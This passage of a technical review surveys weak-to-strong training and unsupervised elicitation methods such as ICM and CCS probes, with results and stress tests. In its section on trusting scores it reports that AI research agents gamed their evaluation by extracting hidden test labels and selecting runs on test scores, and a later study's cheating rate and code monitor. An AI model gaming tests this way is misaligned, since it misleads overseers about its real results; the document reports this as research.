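It keeps the top half, with equal numbers of each class, and finetunes the strong model on those items.

Like the agents' method, EleutherAI's probe-based filtering used agreement between weak labels and the strong model's activations, but it did worse than plain training. EleutherAI fitted its probe to the same labels it was checking, whereas the agents' method predicts each label with a probe that was not trained on it. The agents' filter also removed half of the data, while EleutherAI's removed a tenth. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so they can't show which difference mattered.

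Neither filter removes systematic errors well, because a mistake that the supervisor repeats on similar items agrees with its neighbors.

The agents called their method Overlap Density. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) had used this name for a different idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They assume that items can contain an easy pattern, which both the weak supervisor and the strong student can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. In film reviews, the easy pattern might be words like "terrible" and the hard one an ironic tone. The supervisor labels a review correctly if it contains the easy pattern. If the review is also ironic, the student can learn from the label that irony indicates a negative review, and then apply this to ironic reviews that lack words like "terrible".

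On this account, the number of overlapping items matters more than the size of the dataset. To find these items, Shin and colleagues first set aside those on which the supervisor has low confidence, since they probably contain only the hard pattern. From the rest, they select the items whose features are most similar to the ones set aside. The agents' version has no such step and favors typical items with predictable labels, so the theory behind overlap density does not directly explain its score.

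### Agreement with a probe, then consistency

The method that scored 0.93 starts by fitting one CCS probe per layer. It keeps the probe with the lowest loss and uses the weak labels to choose that probe's sign.

The probe's answers then determine how often each training item appears. If the probe and the weak label agree, the item's weight is the higher of their confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower confidence multiplied by a small constant. For example, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and a constant of 0.1, the weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they disagree. The item therefore appears about 13 times as often when they agree. The student trains for one pass on this resampled dataset, using the weak labels.

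After that, the method stops using labels. It makes small random changes to the student's LoRA weights and measures whether each change, or its exact opposite, makes the predictions more confident and consistent. Then it moves the weights in the better direction. Let p be the student's probability that A is better, and q its probability for the response in first place after the two swap positions. The score, averaged over 200 unlabeled training pairs, is

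(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|.

| Student's behavior | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in either order | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever response comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The score penalizes favoring a position, but it doesn't depend on whether A is better. A student that confidently preferred longer responses would score close to the maximum of 1. So the weak labels have to steer the student toward the right preference first, and this stage then makes that preference more definite. The method repeats everything with 16 random seeds and averages the predictions after dropping the most extreme ones. Averaging can raise accuracy by itself, and the post doesn't give separate results for each part.

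For comparison, two simpler discoveries scored 0.68 and 0.62. The first trains on the supervisor's most confident half of the labels, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, without using the strong model's predictions. The second has two copies of the strong model each label the half of the data it was not trained on, as Ye and colleagues did, and then softens the labels that are hard for the student to learn.

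### How far to trust the scores

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could use test scores to guide their search. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one. Some also worked out hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. On a test set of 1,000 items with a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, changing one prediction moves PGR by 0.005, so each comparison reveals one true label.

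These tricks probably can't explain most of the gain. The agents extracted the labels of the five test items they were least certain about, which would add at most 0.025 in this example. Picking the best of many runs inflates scores more. If chance moves PGR by 0.05 in a typical run, the best of 100 equally good runs will score about 0.13 too high. An error that large makes the ranking of the 0.75 and 0.78 methods meaningless, but it is far smaller than the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

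Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the behavior only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the setup.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers moved two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the student judges whether a solution is correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods themselves:

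| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | not given separately | 0.75 | below 0 |

The second method failed on coding because it depends on the strong model's answers before finetuning, which were much worse on coding than on mathematics. The main risk of weighing the strong model's judgment against weak labels is that doing so can cause harm on tasks where that judgment is poor.

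These tasks also had loopholes. In mathematics, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, and one agent relied on this. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them. Wen and colleagues found that methods built on such patterns still scored well on the harder test sets, so a good score there doesn't rule out a shortcut.

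### Stricter tests in later work

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), changed how the agents' work is scored. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. They submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test items. They had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and another benchmark was hidden from them. A monitoring model also read their code before each run.

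The best methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviors. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. This suggests that the earlier study, which searched on a single task, was poorly suited to finding general methods. Anthropic's summary reports cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%.

The summary also describes a larger-scale trial in which agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, they closed 65% of its gap to perfect safety scores, compared with 72% for the released model. As in weak-to-strong training, a weaker model was improving a stronger one, but the stronger model did not learn from the weaker one's labels, and benchmarks measured success. The result therefore doesn't show that the April study's label-correction methods work on large models.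 It does suggest that agents may do better searching on the large model directly than transferring a method from a small one.

Checking such work is still hard to automate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the HackBench benchmark and finds that current research agents are not good enough at locating hacks.

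## Training with no weak labels at all

A developer who trusts the strong model more than its supervisor could discard the weak labels. In unsupervised elicitation, the pretrained model labels the training items and then trains on its own labels. Strong-to-strong training also uses the model's own predictions, but those come from a student that learned the task from weak labels.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label well from the others, whereas CCS, the unsupervised probe described earlier, relies only on the consistency between a statement and its negation.

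### Scoring a set of labels

Every training item is a claim to be labeled True or False, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The main part of ICM's score is mutual predictability:

P = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled items)

To compute one term, ICM puts the other items and their current labels into the model's prompt, adds item i, and reads off the probability the model assigns to item i's label. P is high when the labels all follow one concept that the model can infer from the examples.

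Giving every item the same label also makes the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore counts contradictions, using simple rules that a person supplies for each task. Two different answers to the same math problem can't both be correct, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. If I is the number of contradictions, the full score is

U = αP − I,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The researchers start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

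The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4. The labeling False, True, False, True avoids both contradictions and matches what the model has learned about harmlessness, so it scores well. The table compares it with three other labelings, using invented probabilities and α = 50. In the last row, I is 4 because the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

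| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.97 | −0.12 | 4 | −10.1 |

The second labeling reverses every answer in the first and is just as consistent, so the CCS loss is the same for both. ICM can distinguish them because the pretrained model has learned what "harmless" means and assigns lower probability to the reversed labels.

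With these numbers, the all-True labeling scores highest by a narrow margin, despite its contradictions. At α = 50, a contradictory pair lowers U no more than a drop of 0.04 in the log probability of a single label does. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U left many contradictions in place, so their search also repairs them directly.

### Searching for the best labels

With 1,000 items there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, so ICM looks for a good one step by step:

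1. Give random labels to a few items, usually eight, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick an item, which may already have a label. Unlabeled items with a logical link to labeled ones are more likely to come up, for example by a factor of 100.
3. Give the item the label that the model considers most probable, given all the current labels.
4. Repair any contradictions this causes. For each contradictory pair, try all the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest U.
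5. If U has risen, keep the new labels. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep them with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise go back to the previous labels.
6. Lower T slightly and repeat from step 2.

This is a form of simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early to avoid getting stuck. T starts at 10 and falls slowly, so the search accepts a drop of 5 in U about 61% of the time at first, but only 4% after 256 steps.

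If the existing labels for a question are wrong, a correct new label will contradict them, and scoring it immediately would usually get it rejected. The search therefore does the repair before the scoring, so that it can change the old labels instead.

ICM starts with random labels for only a few items. With no labeled examples, the model had too little context to understand the task and was close to guessing. Starting with random labels or direct predictions for every item often trapped the search in a poor solution. In a test on 128 items per task, ICM needed between 2.0 and 3.9 steps per item. Once the labels were finished, the researchers either finetuned the pretrained model on them or put them in its prompt as examples.

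### Results against true labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3 models, with 2,000 to 2,600 training items for each of three standard tasks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it compares two responses to a user's request. The researchers added a fourth task, in which the model guesses the gender of a blog's author. The table gives test accuracy.

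| Source of training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% | – |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| None (CCS probe) | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% | – |

ICM came within about a point of true labels wherever the researchers had them. It beat CCS by 10 to 28 points, even though they used true answers to choose the best layer and sign for the CCS probe. ICM also beat human labels on Alpaca, but those labels were not a ceiling, because each came from one annotator while the test answers came from a majority vote among four.

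The Llama models scored 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA when asked directly, without examples. The researchers at first doubted that a method without labels could raise these scores so much. They reran the experiments on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one coauthor used different code to independently replicate the findings on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

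The author-gender task is the closest to the problem behind weak-to-strong generalization, because people are bad at it. The model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judges which one the man wrote. Labels from five human annotators were 60% accurate on the test items and 53.8% accurate on the 48 training examples. ICM reached about 80%, the same as true labels. Prompting the model with the human labels did much worse than ICM, which was given no labels.

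The researchers then tried ICM on a commercial chatbot. They used it with the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and trained an assistant against that reward model. They trained a second assistant against a reward model built from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. When a Claude 4 Opus reward model scored their responses, the two assistants did equally well on average. The unsupervised one was better on chat and safety, and worse on math and coding.

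The Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the unsupervised one. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the human-supervised Sonnet model reached 66%. When human labels were scarce, ICM did better. Training with ICM on 5,000 unlabeled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet and by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

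For these experiments, the researchers replaced the search with a faster variant, because thousands of long conversations don't fit in one prompt. The pretrained model first labels everything directly. The procedure then splits the data into parts and relabels each part with a copy of the model finetuned on the others. Within each group of linked items, the most confident prediction overrides any that contradict it. This is close to strong-to-strong training without a weak supervisor, but unlike in EleutherAI's version, the model never relabels items it was just trained on, and the consistency rules add some information from outside the model.

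Other groups have also reported good results with ICM. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to 2,024 everyday moral judgments and reached at least 81% accuracy with each of four open models, about the same as finetuning on human labels. On a second benchmark, ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant.

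### Why equally accurate labels can differ

Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with labels that were equally accurate but had random errors, using each set as examples in the prompt. ICM's labels were substantially better on every task, which suggests that ICM's success isn't just due to the models tolerating label errors. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels work better because they fit the model's own understanding of what a correct answer is.

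*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) repeated this comparison on surveys, where the model predicts the most common answer in a country or among supporters of a political party. With Llama 3.1 70B, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy on the country questions and 81.9% on the party questions, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% for true labels. Labels as accurate as ICM's but with random errors led to accuracy about 8 points lower on both. On the country questions, they were no better than no examples.

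These results seem to conflict with the simulated-error experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which random errors did the least harm. The results probably differ because the model used the labels differently. Burns and colleagues trained on large datasets, where random errors average out. Here the labels were in a prompt, which holds at most a few hundred examples, so random errors can obscure the concept the examples are meant to show.

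The errors that remain in ICM's labels fit the strong model's own concepts, so the model is already likely to predict them. Training on these errors therefore doesn't correct the model, which is also a drawback of strong-to-strong training.

### How much of ICM is necessary?

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues asked which parts of ICM produce its gains. They built simpler methods from ICM's separate ingredients, without the search for mutual predictability, and tested them on the same datasets. They compared the model's performance with no examples to its performance with many correctly labeled ones, and measured how much of that gap each method closed.

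Few-shot prompts with random labels already closed 53% to 93% of that gap. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought the model within a point of its accuracy with correct examples. On GSM8K, four randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points. Accuracy with random labels peaked at around 61%, compared with around 68% with correct examples.

Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the benefit must come from the examples themselves, which show the model the format and make the task more salient. The model was therefore already able to answer many of the questions, and testing it without examples had greatly understated its ability.

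Adding bootstrapping and a consistency step closed most of the remaining gap. Bootstrapping uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples in the next round's prompt. In the consistency step, between rounds, the most confident prediction overrules the ones it contradicts. Together, the two methods recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91% to 99% with finetuning. Choosing only the most confident predictions as examples added little.

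Part of the original improvement also came from a formatting problem. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a space. A word rarely follows a separate space token in Llama models' training data, so the models tended to predict numbers instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space slightly improved accuracy for direct questioning and considerably improved it for few-shot prompts with random labels. On the author-gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without any examples, rather than 65%, and about 78% with many true labels, which left very little for ICM to elicit.

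They could not reproduce ICM's own results, even with the official code and settings that ICM's developers confirmed. The accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 items. On author gender, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Someone without true labels would not know when to stop the search. Other researchers told them of similar problems, though the results of Alizadeh and colleagues and Mahbub and colleagues show that ICM has worked for some researchers.

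ICM also takes a lot of compute. Each step recalculates the probability of every existing label, so the number of passes through the model grows with the square of the number of items. Labeling 256 items takes at least 33,000 passes, and labeling 2,560 takes at least 3.3 million. In the reruns, labeling 256 items with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 items.

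### A leak in TruthfulQA

ICM's highest score, 90.9% on TruthfulQA, is probably inflated because its consistency rule appears to have used the true labels. The paper describes the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually used required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels if they differed.

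One example is the question "What is the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government?" The proposed answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same correct label, so the rule requires the method to label them all True or all False. If the model confidently labels Rome False because it is a capital, the rule makes the other three False too, however the model would have labeled them separately. The method therefore gets information about which answers share a label, though it never sees the label itself.

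The GSM8K and Alpaca rules don't have this problem, since anyone can check whether two numbers differ or two rankings conflict without knowing the right answer. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the leaky TruthfulQA rule to make their comparison fair, so their results on that dataset have the same weakness.

### More data, and more rounds

The near-tie with true labels held for training sets of about 2,000 items. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labeled examples, and when Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, finetuning on true labels improved by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods they tested improved less, and most didn't improve at all. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes over the data. They didn't test ICM at this scale, where it would take too much compute.

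Their explanation is that a large set of true labels adds new knowledge to the model, whereas a small set mostly draws out knowledge the model already has. The model's own labels can't add knowledge in the same way, so whether they are as good as true labels depends on how many true labels a developer could otherwise have collected.

Generating one fixed set of labels avoided the collapse, which suggests that the risk comes from repeatedly updating the labels from a model that is training on them. Reinforcement learning shows the same pattern. In mathematics, a model usually earns a reward when its answer matches a known solution, but in unsupervised training it can earn the reward by matching its own most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that methods of this kind at first keep pace with training on true answers and then collapse, with the reward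 still rising while accuracy falls. Training strengthens whatever answer the model initially prefers, so it helps only where the model's confident answers tend to be correct.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests this explanation by removing the wrong answers from the training signal. Performance remained stable without them, but when they were left in, the accuracy of the model's own labels kept declining until training collapsed. Removing only the wrong answers requires knowing the right ones, so the experiment identifies the cause of the problem but doesn't solve it.

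### Coherence as trust in the pretrained model

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its log probability under the pretrained model, adding one answer at a time:

coherence = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

The negative of the coherence score is the number of bits needed to encode the answers with the pretrained model. Coherent answers are therefore easy to compress, and maximizing coherence means choosing the whole set of answers that has the highest probability under the pretrained model.

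Their example asks which sauce a person uses on burgers and which on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3. The four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, each have a probability of 0.175. Mustard is therefore more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. Choosing each answer separately would miss the most likely pair, mayonnaise on both, which has a coherence of −1.74 bits against −2.51 for each of the others.

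ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but it predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones. For example, a pair of sauces might have a probability of only 0.001, with neither sauce ever occurring without the other. Each sauce then predicts the other perfectly, so the pair's mutual predictability is zero, the highest possible value and the same as for mayonnaise on both. Its coherence, however, is about −10 bits. So ICM's score can favor answers that predict one another even if the pretrained model gives the whole set a very low probability.

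Qiu and colleagues also show that a simple form of bootstrapping samples sets of answers roughly in proportion to their probability under the pretrained model. This may help explain why Shrivastava and colleagues got results close to ICM's without searching for mutual predictability.

The main theorem concerns a developer who has N true labels and many unlabeled questions. The developer chooses the set of answers with the best accuracy on the labeled questions, minus a penalty that grows with the number of bits the set needs under some prior. With probability 1 − δ, and up to a vanishing correction,

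accuracy ≥ A − √(2ℓ/N) + √(2/(Nℓ)) × (H − KL),

where ℓ = log₂(1/δ). A is the average accuracy of answer sets drawn from a reference distribution, such as the one that generated the true answers, and H is that distribution's entropy. KL is its divergence from the chosen prior. Only this last quantity depends on the prior, so the guarantee is strongest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution behind the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior anyone can obtain in practice.

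This theorem formalizes EleutherAI's advice to rely on the strong model's prior, but it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the order of the examples does not affect the joint probability, which is true of a Bayesian learner but only roughly true of a language model. It also requires ℓ to be much larger than the number of bits in the answers. The theorem ranks priors by the accuracy it guarantees, and that guarantee can be very weak. Suppose the pretrained model needs half a bit for each of 1,000 questions, or 500 bits in total. If ℓ is 5,000, the guaranteed accuracy is at most 10%, even with 10,000 true labels.

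Qiu and colleagues note that a method with the best worst-case bound can still perform worse than other methods on typical problems, and that they have not compared coherence with other forms of regularization.

The larger gap is that the theorem assumes N true labels, while ICM uses none. They conjecture that the pretraining data can replace the labeled examples, so that maximizing coherence alone approximates the penalized objective with a well-chosen number of unlabeled questions. Their argument is heuristic. Too many unlabeled questions could overwhelm what the model learned in pretraining, which would be consistent with the collapses on large training sets.

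Their experiments support the idea at a small scale. Llama 3.2 1B repeatedly re-answered 100 math problems, each time with its current answers to other problems in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate test questions. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, so many runs had lost accuracy by the end. Identifying the best round would require true labels. In early trials, the procedure was unstable and sometimes collapsed. The team reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt instead of the updated one. Like the log-confidence loss, this anchors self-training to a fixed source, but the source is the original model instead of a weak supervisor.

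### What weak labels still contribute

ICM needs no labels because a person describes the task to the model in words. The claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" specifies the concept, and the consistency rules add some structure. The group's June 2025 summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, acknowledges that people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles, because the method gives them limited control over the resulting model's behavior. In plain weak-to-strong training, the student gets much of its information about the task from the labels, which show what the developer wants it to predict out of the many things it could.

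If the prompt doesn't identify the task, the model can't recover it without labels. ICM, for instance, did no better than guessing when the right answer depended on an arbitrary preference that the prompt never mentioned. Labels can supply the missing information even when many of them are wrong. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and its errors are random, each yes-or-no label carries at most 0.029 bits of information. Picking one task out of 1,000 equally plausible ones takes about 10 bits, so roughly 340 such labels could be enough. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, about 36 could be enough. Datasets for weak-to-strong training usually contain thousands of labels, far more than needed to identify the task under these ideal conditions.

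Outside labels also help where the model knows little. Mahbub and colleagues took the three countries on which ICM did worst and added four human labels for each, on the questions where ICM was least certain. They then ran the search again with those labels held fixed. For Nigeria, accuracy rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. Because they had picked the countries for their low scores, some improvement was likely by chance, but that doesn't explain the advantage over random questions. These were true labels, and a weak supervisor might well get such questions wrong.

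The base model must also be good enough. In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of four datasets. In the later study by Wen and colleagues, the AI agents easily beat hand-tuned methods, including a simpler form of unsupervised elicitation based on the strong model's direct answers.

A developer could also use weak labels to check the result of an unsupervised search, much as weak labels can determine the sign of a CCS probe. If the search had found an unrelated concept, its labels would agree with the weak ones on only about half of the items. The check fails if the supervisor and the strong model are biased toward the same wrong concept. If both favor longer answers, for example, labels based on length could agree with the weak labels more often than correct labels would.

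## When the answer most salient to the model is wrong

All the methods that give more weight to the strong model's own judgment assume that this judgment tends to be correct. Wen and colleagues, who developed ICM, designed a task on which this assumption fails. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and labeled that poem as the better one. Llama 70B was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

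This failure is fairly harmless. The model's standard for a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so its labels are right about half the time. But ICM's score may not reveal the problem, because labels based on that standard can predict one another very well. The failure is more dangerous when another concept is more salient to the model than the truth and resembles the truth closely enough to be mistaken for it.

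### A character's opinion

CCS, the unsupervised probe trained for consistency between a statement and its negation, can learn a property other than truth. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 for the statement and p⁻ = 0 for its negation whenever the question begins with "What", and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the probe is always certain, so its CCS loss is zero, even though its answers depend only on the first word of the question. The same is possible for any other yes-or-no property of a question.

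*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every such property has a probe with the lowest possible loss. It also proves, for a slightly corrected loss, that given any probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The loss alone is therefore no reason to expect the probe's answers to be true, and the outcome depends on inductive bias. The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express all these solutions or that training would find them.

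To see what that bias favors, the researchers added distractions to film reviews that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had to classify as positive or negative. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the last word.

A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. CCS and two standard clustering methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. A logistic probe trained on the true labels still worked well, so the sentiment was present in the activations but less prominent than Alice's opinion.

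Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes may not represent Alice's beliefs at all. A probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word for her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. She was correct except on texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the wrong answer she would have given, though they did well on other topics. The clustering methods mostly avoided this error.

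Even ordinary changes to a prompt's wording changed the results. On TruthfulQA, telling the model to take each question literally made the unsupervised methods more accurate with Chinchilla, but the improvement was less consistent with other models. A developer without labels would have no principled way to choose the better prompt.

In a companion post on the Alignment Forum, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that methods that come after CCS will have the same problem. A capable language model has to represent what many different people believe in order to predict their writing, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. They think it over 95% likely that CCS won't directly help with alignment, and 70% likely that the wider family of consistency methods won't either. They also tried to show CCS picking up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance,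 but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes.

Wen and colleagues answer that ICM avoids this problem by also requiring each label to be predictable from the others. That requirement alone isn't enough, because labels that match Alice's opinion also meet it. ICM's prompt is a better protection because it names the concept the developer wants.

### The 2026 stress tests

Naming the concept turned out to be unreliable protection in a set of tests from February 2026. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy in three ways. No other feature in them is more salient than the truth, the training sets are balanced, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets without these conveniences and tried four kinds of method on pretrained Llama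 3.1 models, which answered without any written reasoning:

| Kind of method | Versions tested |
|---|---|
| Prompting | No examples, randomly labeled examples, or examples with bootstrapped labels |
| Unsupervised probes | CCS, a random direction, or the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most (PCA) |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe fitted to correctly labeled comparisons of two numbers |
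| Combinations | CCS plus the easy labels, or ensembles of up to 256 probes |

The researchers used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because Shrivastava and colleagues had found it about as accurate with much less compute. They also used true labels to choose each probe's sign, which gave the unsupervised probes some help.

The tests of salience used the 8-billion-parameter model. In the simplest ones, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to a grade-school math problem and judged which was better. The researchers attached a cue to one of the two at random:

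- **Sycophancy.** The prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy.
- **Punctuation.** The solution had extra exclamation points, question marks and periods. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- **Tense.** The solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

A 10-point loss in accuracy can mean that the cue decides a large share of the answers. Suppose a method is normally 75% accurate. If it follows the professor on 40% of problems and gets half of those right, its accuracy falls to 65%.

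The random assignment also makes the error easy to see. Real professors are usually right, so a method that always followed a professor who was right 90% of the time would be 90% accurate. It would fail only on the questions the professor got wrong, where a developer most needs the strong model's own judgment.

Two datasets contained natural distractions instead of added ones. One of them, LIAR, consists of political statements labeled independently for factual correctness and political leaning. When the researchers asked which statements were left-wing, every method correctly sorted them mainly by leaning. When they asked which statements were factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles still matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels.

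The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains reader comments from news sites. The task was to identify sexually explicit comments, but the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as closely as the explicitness labels, or more closely.

An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of the political statements are true, so part of the LIAR result could come from missing knowledge. But these methods produced labels that were supposed to indicate factual accuracy and instead had a systematic political bias. A student trained on those labels would learn the bias, whereas random guesses would have added only harmless noise.

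### Rare cases and questions without an answer

Many uses of such methods involve looking for something rare, such as malicious code among mostly safe programs. CCS should struggle here because it normalizes the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately. If every claim in the training set is false, all the "Yes" texts are false and all the "No" texts are true. Subtracting each group's average activation should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words.

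The results on math only partly confirm this. CCS and PCA probes did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on a balanced set, but they did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

Imbalance was a bigger problem on a more realistic task. Each item was a sequence of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer, and the malicious sequences ended by downloading and running dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUC above 0.75.

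The imbalance did not affect the easy-to-hard probe, because the probe learned only from comparisons of numbers. The probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. According to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), performance was already low on balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length.

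Some weak-to-strong methods also depend on balanced classes. The log-confidence loss, as OpenAI used it, hardens the strong model's predictions so that half of each batch is labeled "yes". If only 1% of the sequences were malicious, at least 49% of them would get the wrong hardened label. Estimating the proportion of each class from the weak model's predictions helps only if the weak model can recognize the rare cases.

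The last test mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, using the 70-billion-parameter model. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions something in between. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(math scores) / Var(all scores),

with equal weight on the two kinds of item. If the math scores are all +1 or −1 and every opinion scores 0, the result is 100%. If the opinions also score +1 or −1 in equal numbers, it is 50%.

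Some methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the math, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. If math and opinion items have the same average score, a relative confidence below 60% means the opinion scores are spread at least four fifths as widely as the math scores. CCS failed because it learned to distinguish math from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

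The log-confidence loss could similarly push a student toward one side of a matter of opinion, because it has no way to leave the question open. If a supervisor rightly gives an opinion 0.5, a student whose prediction is slightly above the threshold gets a target of 0.75 when α is 0.5, and 0.875 when α is 0.75.

### What ensembles and easy labels add

Canavan and colleagues had two ideas for making the methods more robust. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that some track the truth even if the most salient one doesn't. The other was to use labels from an easy task to favor the right probes.

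One version of the ensemble reverses a probe's votes if it agrees with the rest on half of the items or fewer. This needs no labels, but it favors whatever concept most of the probes share. Another version gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy number comparisons. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 on those comparisons counts about 20 times as much as one with an AUC of 0.6.

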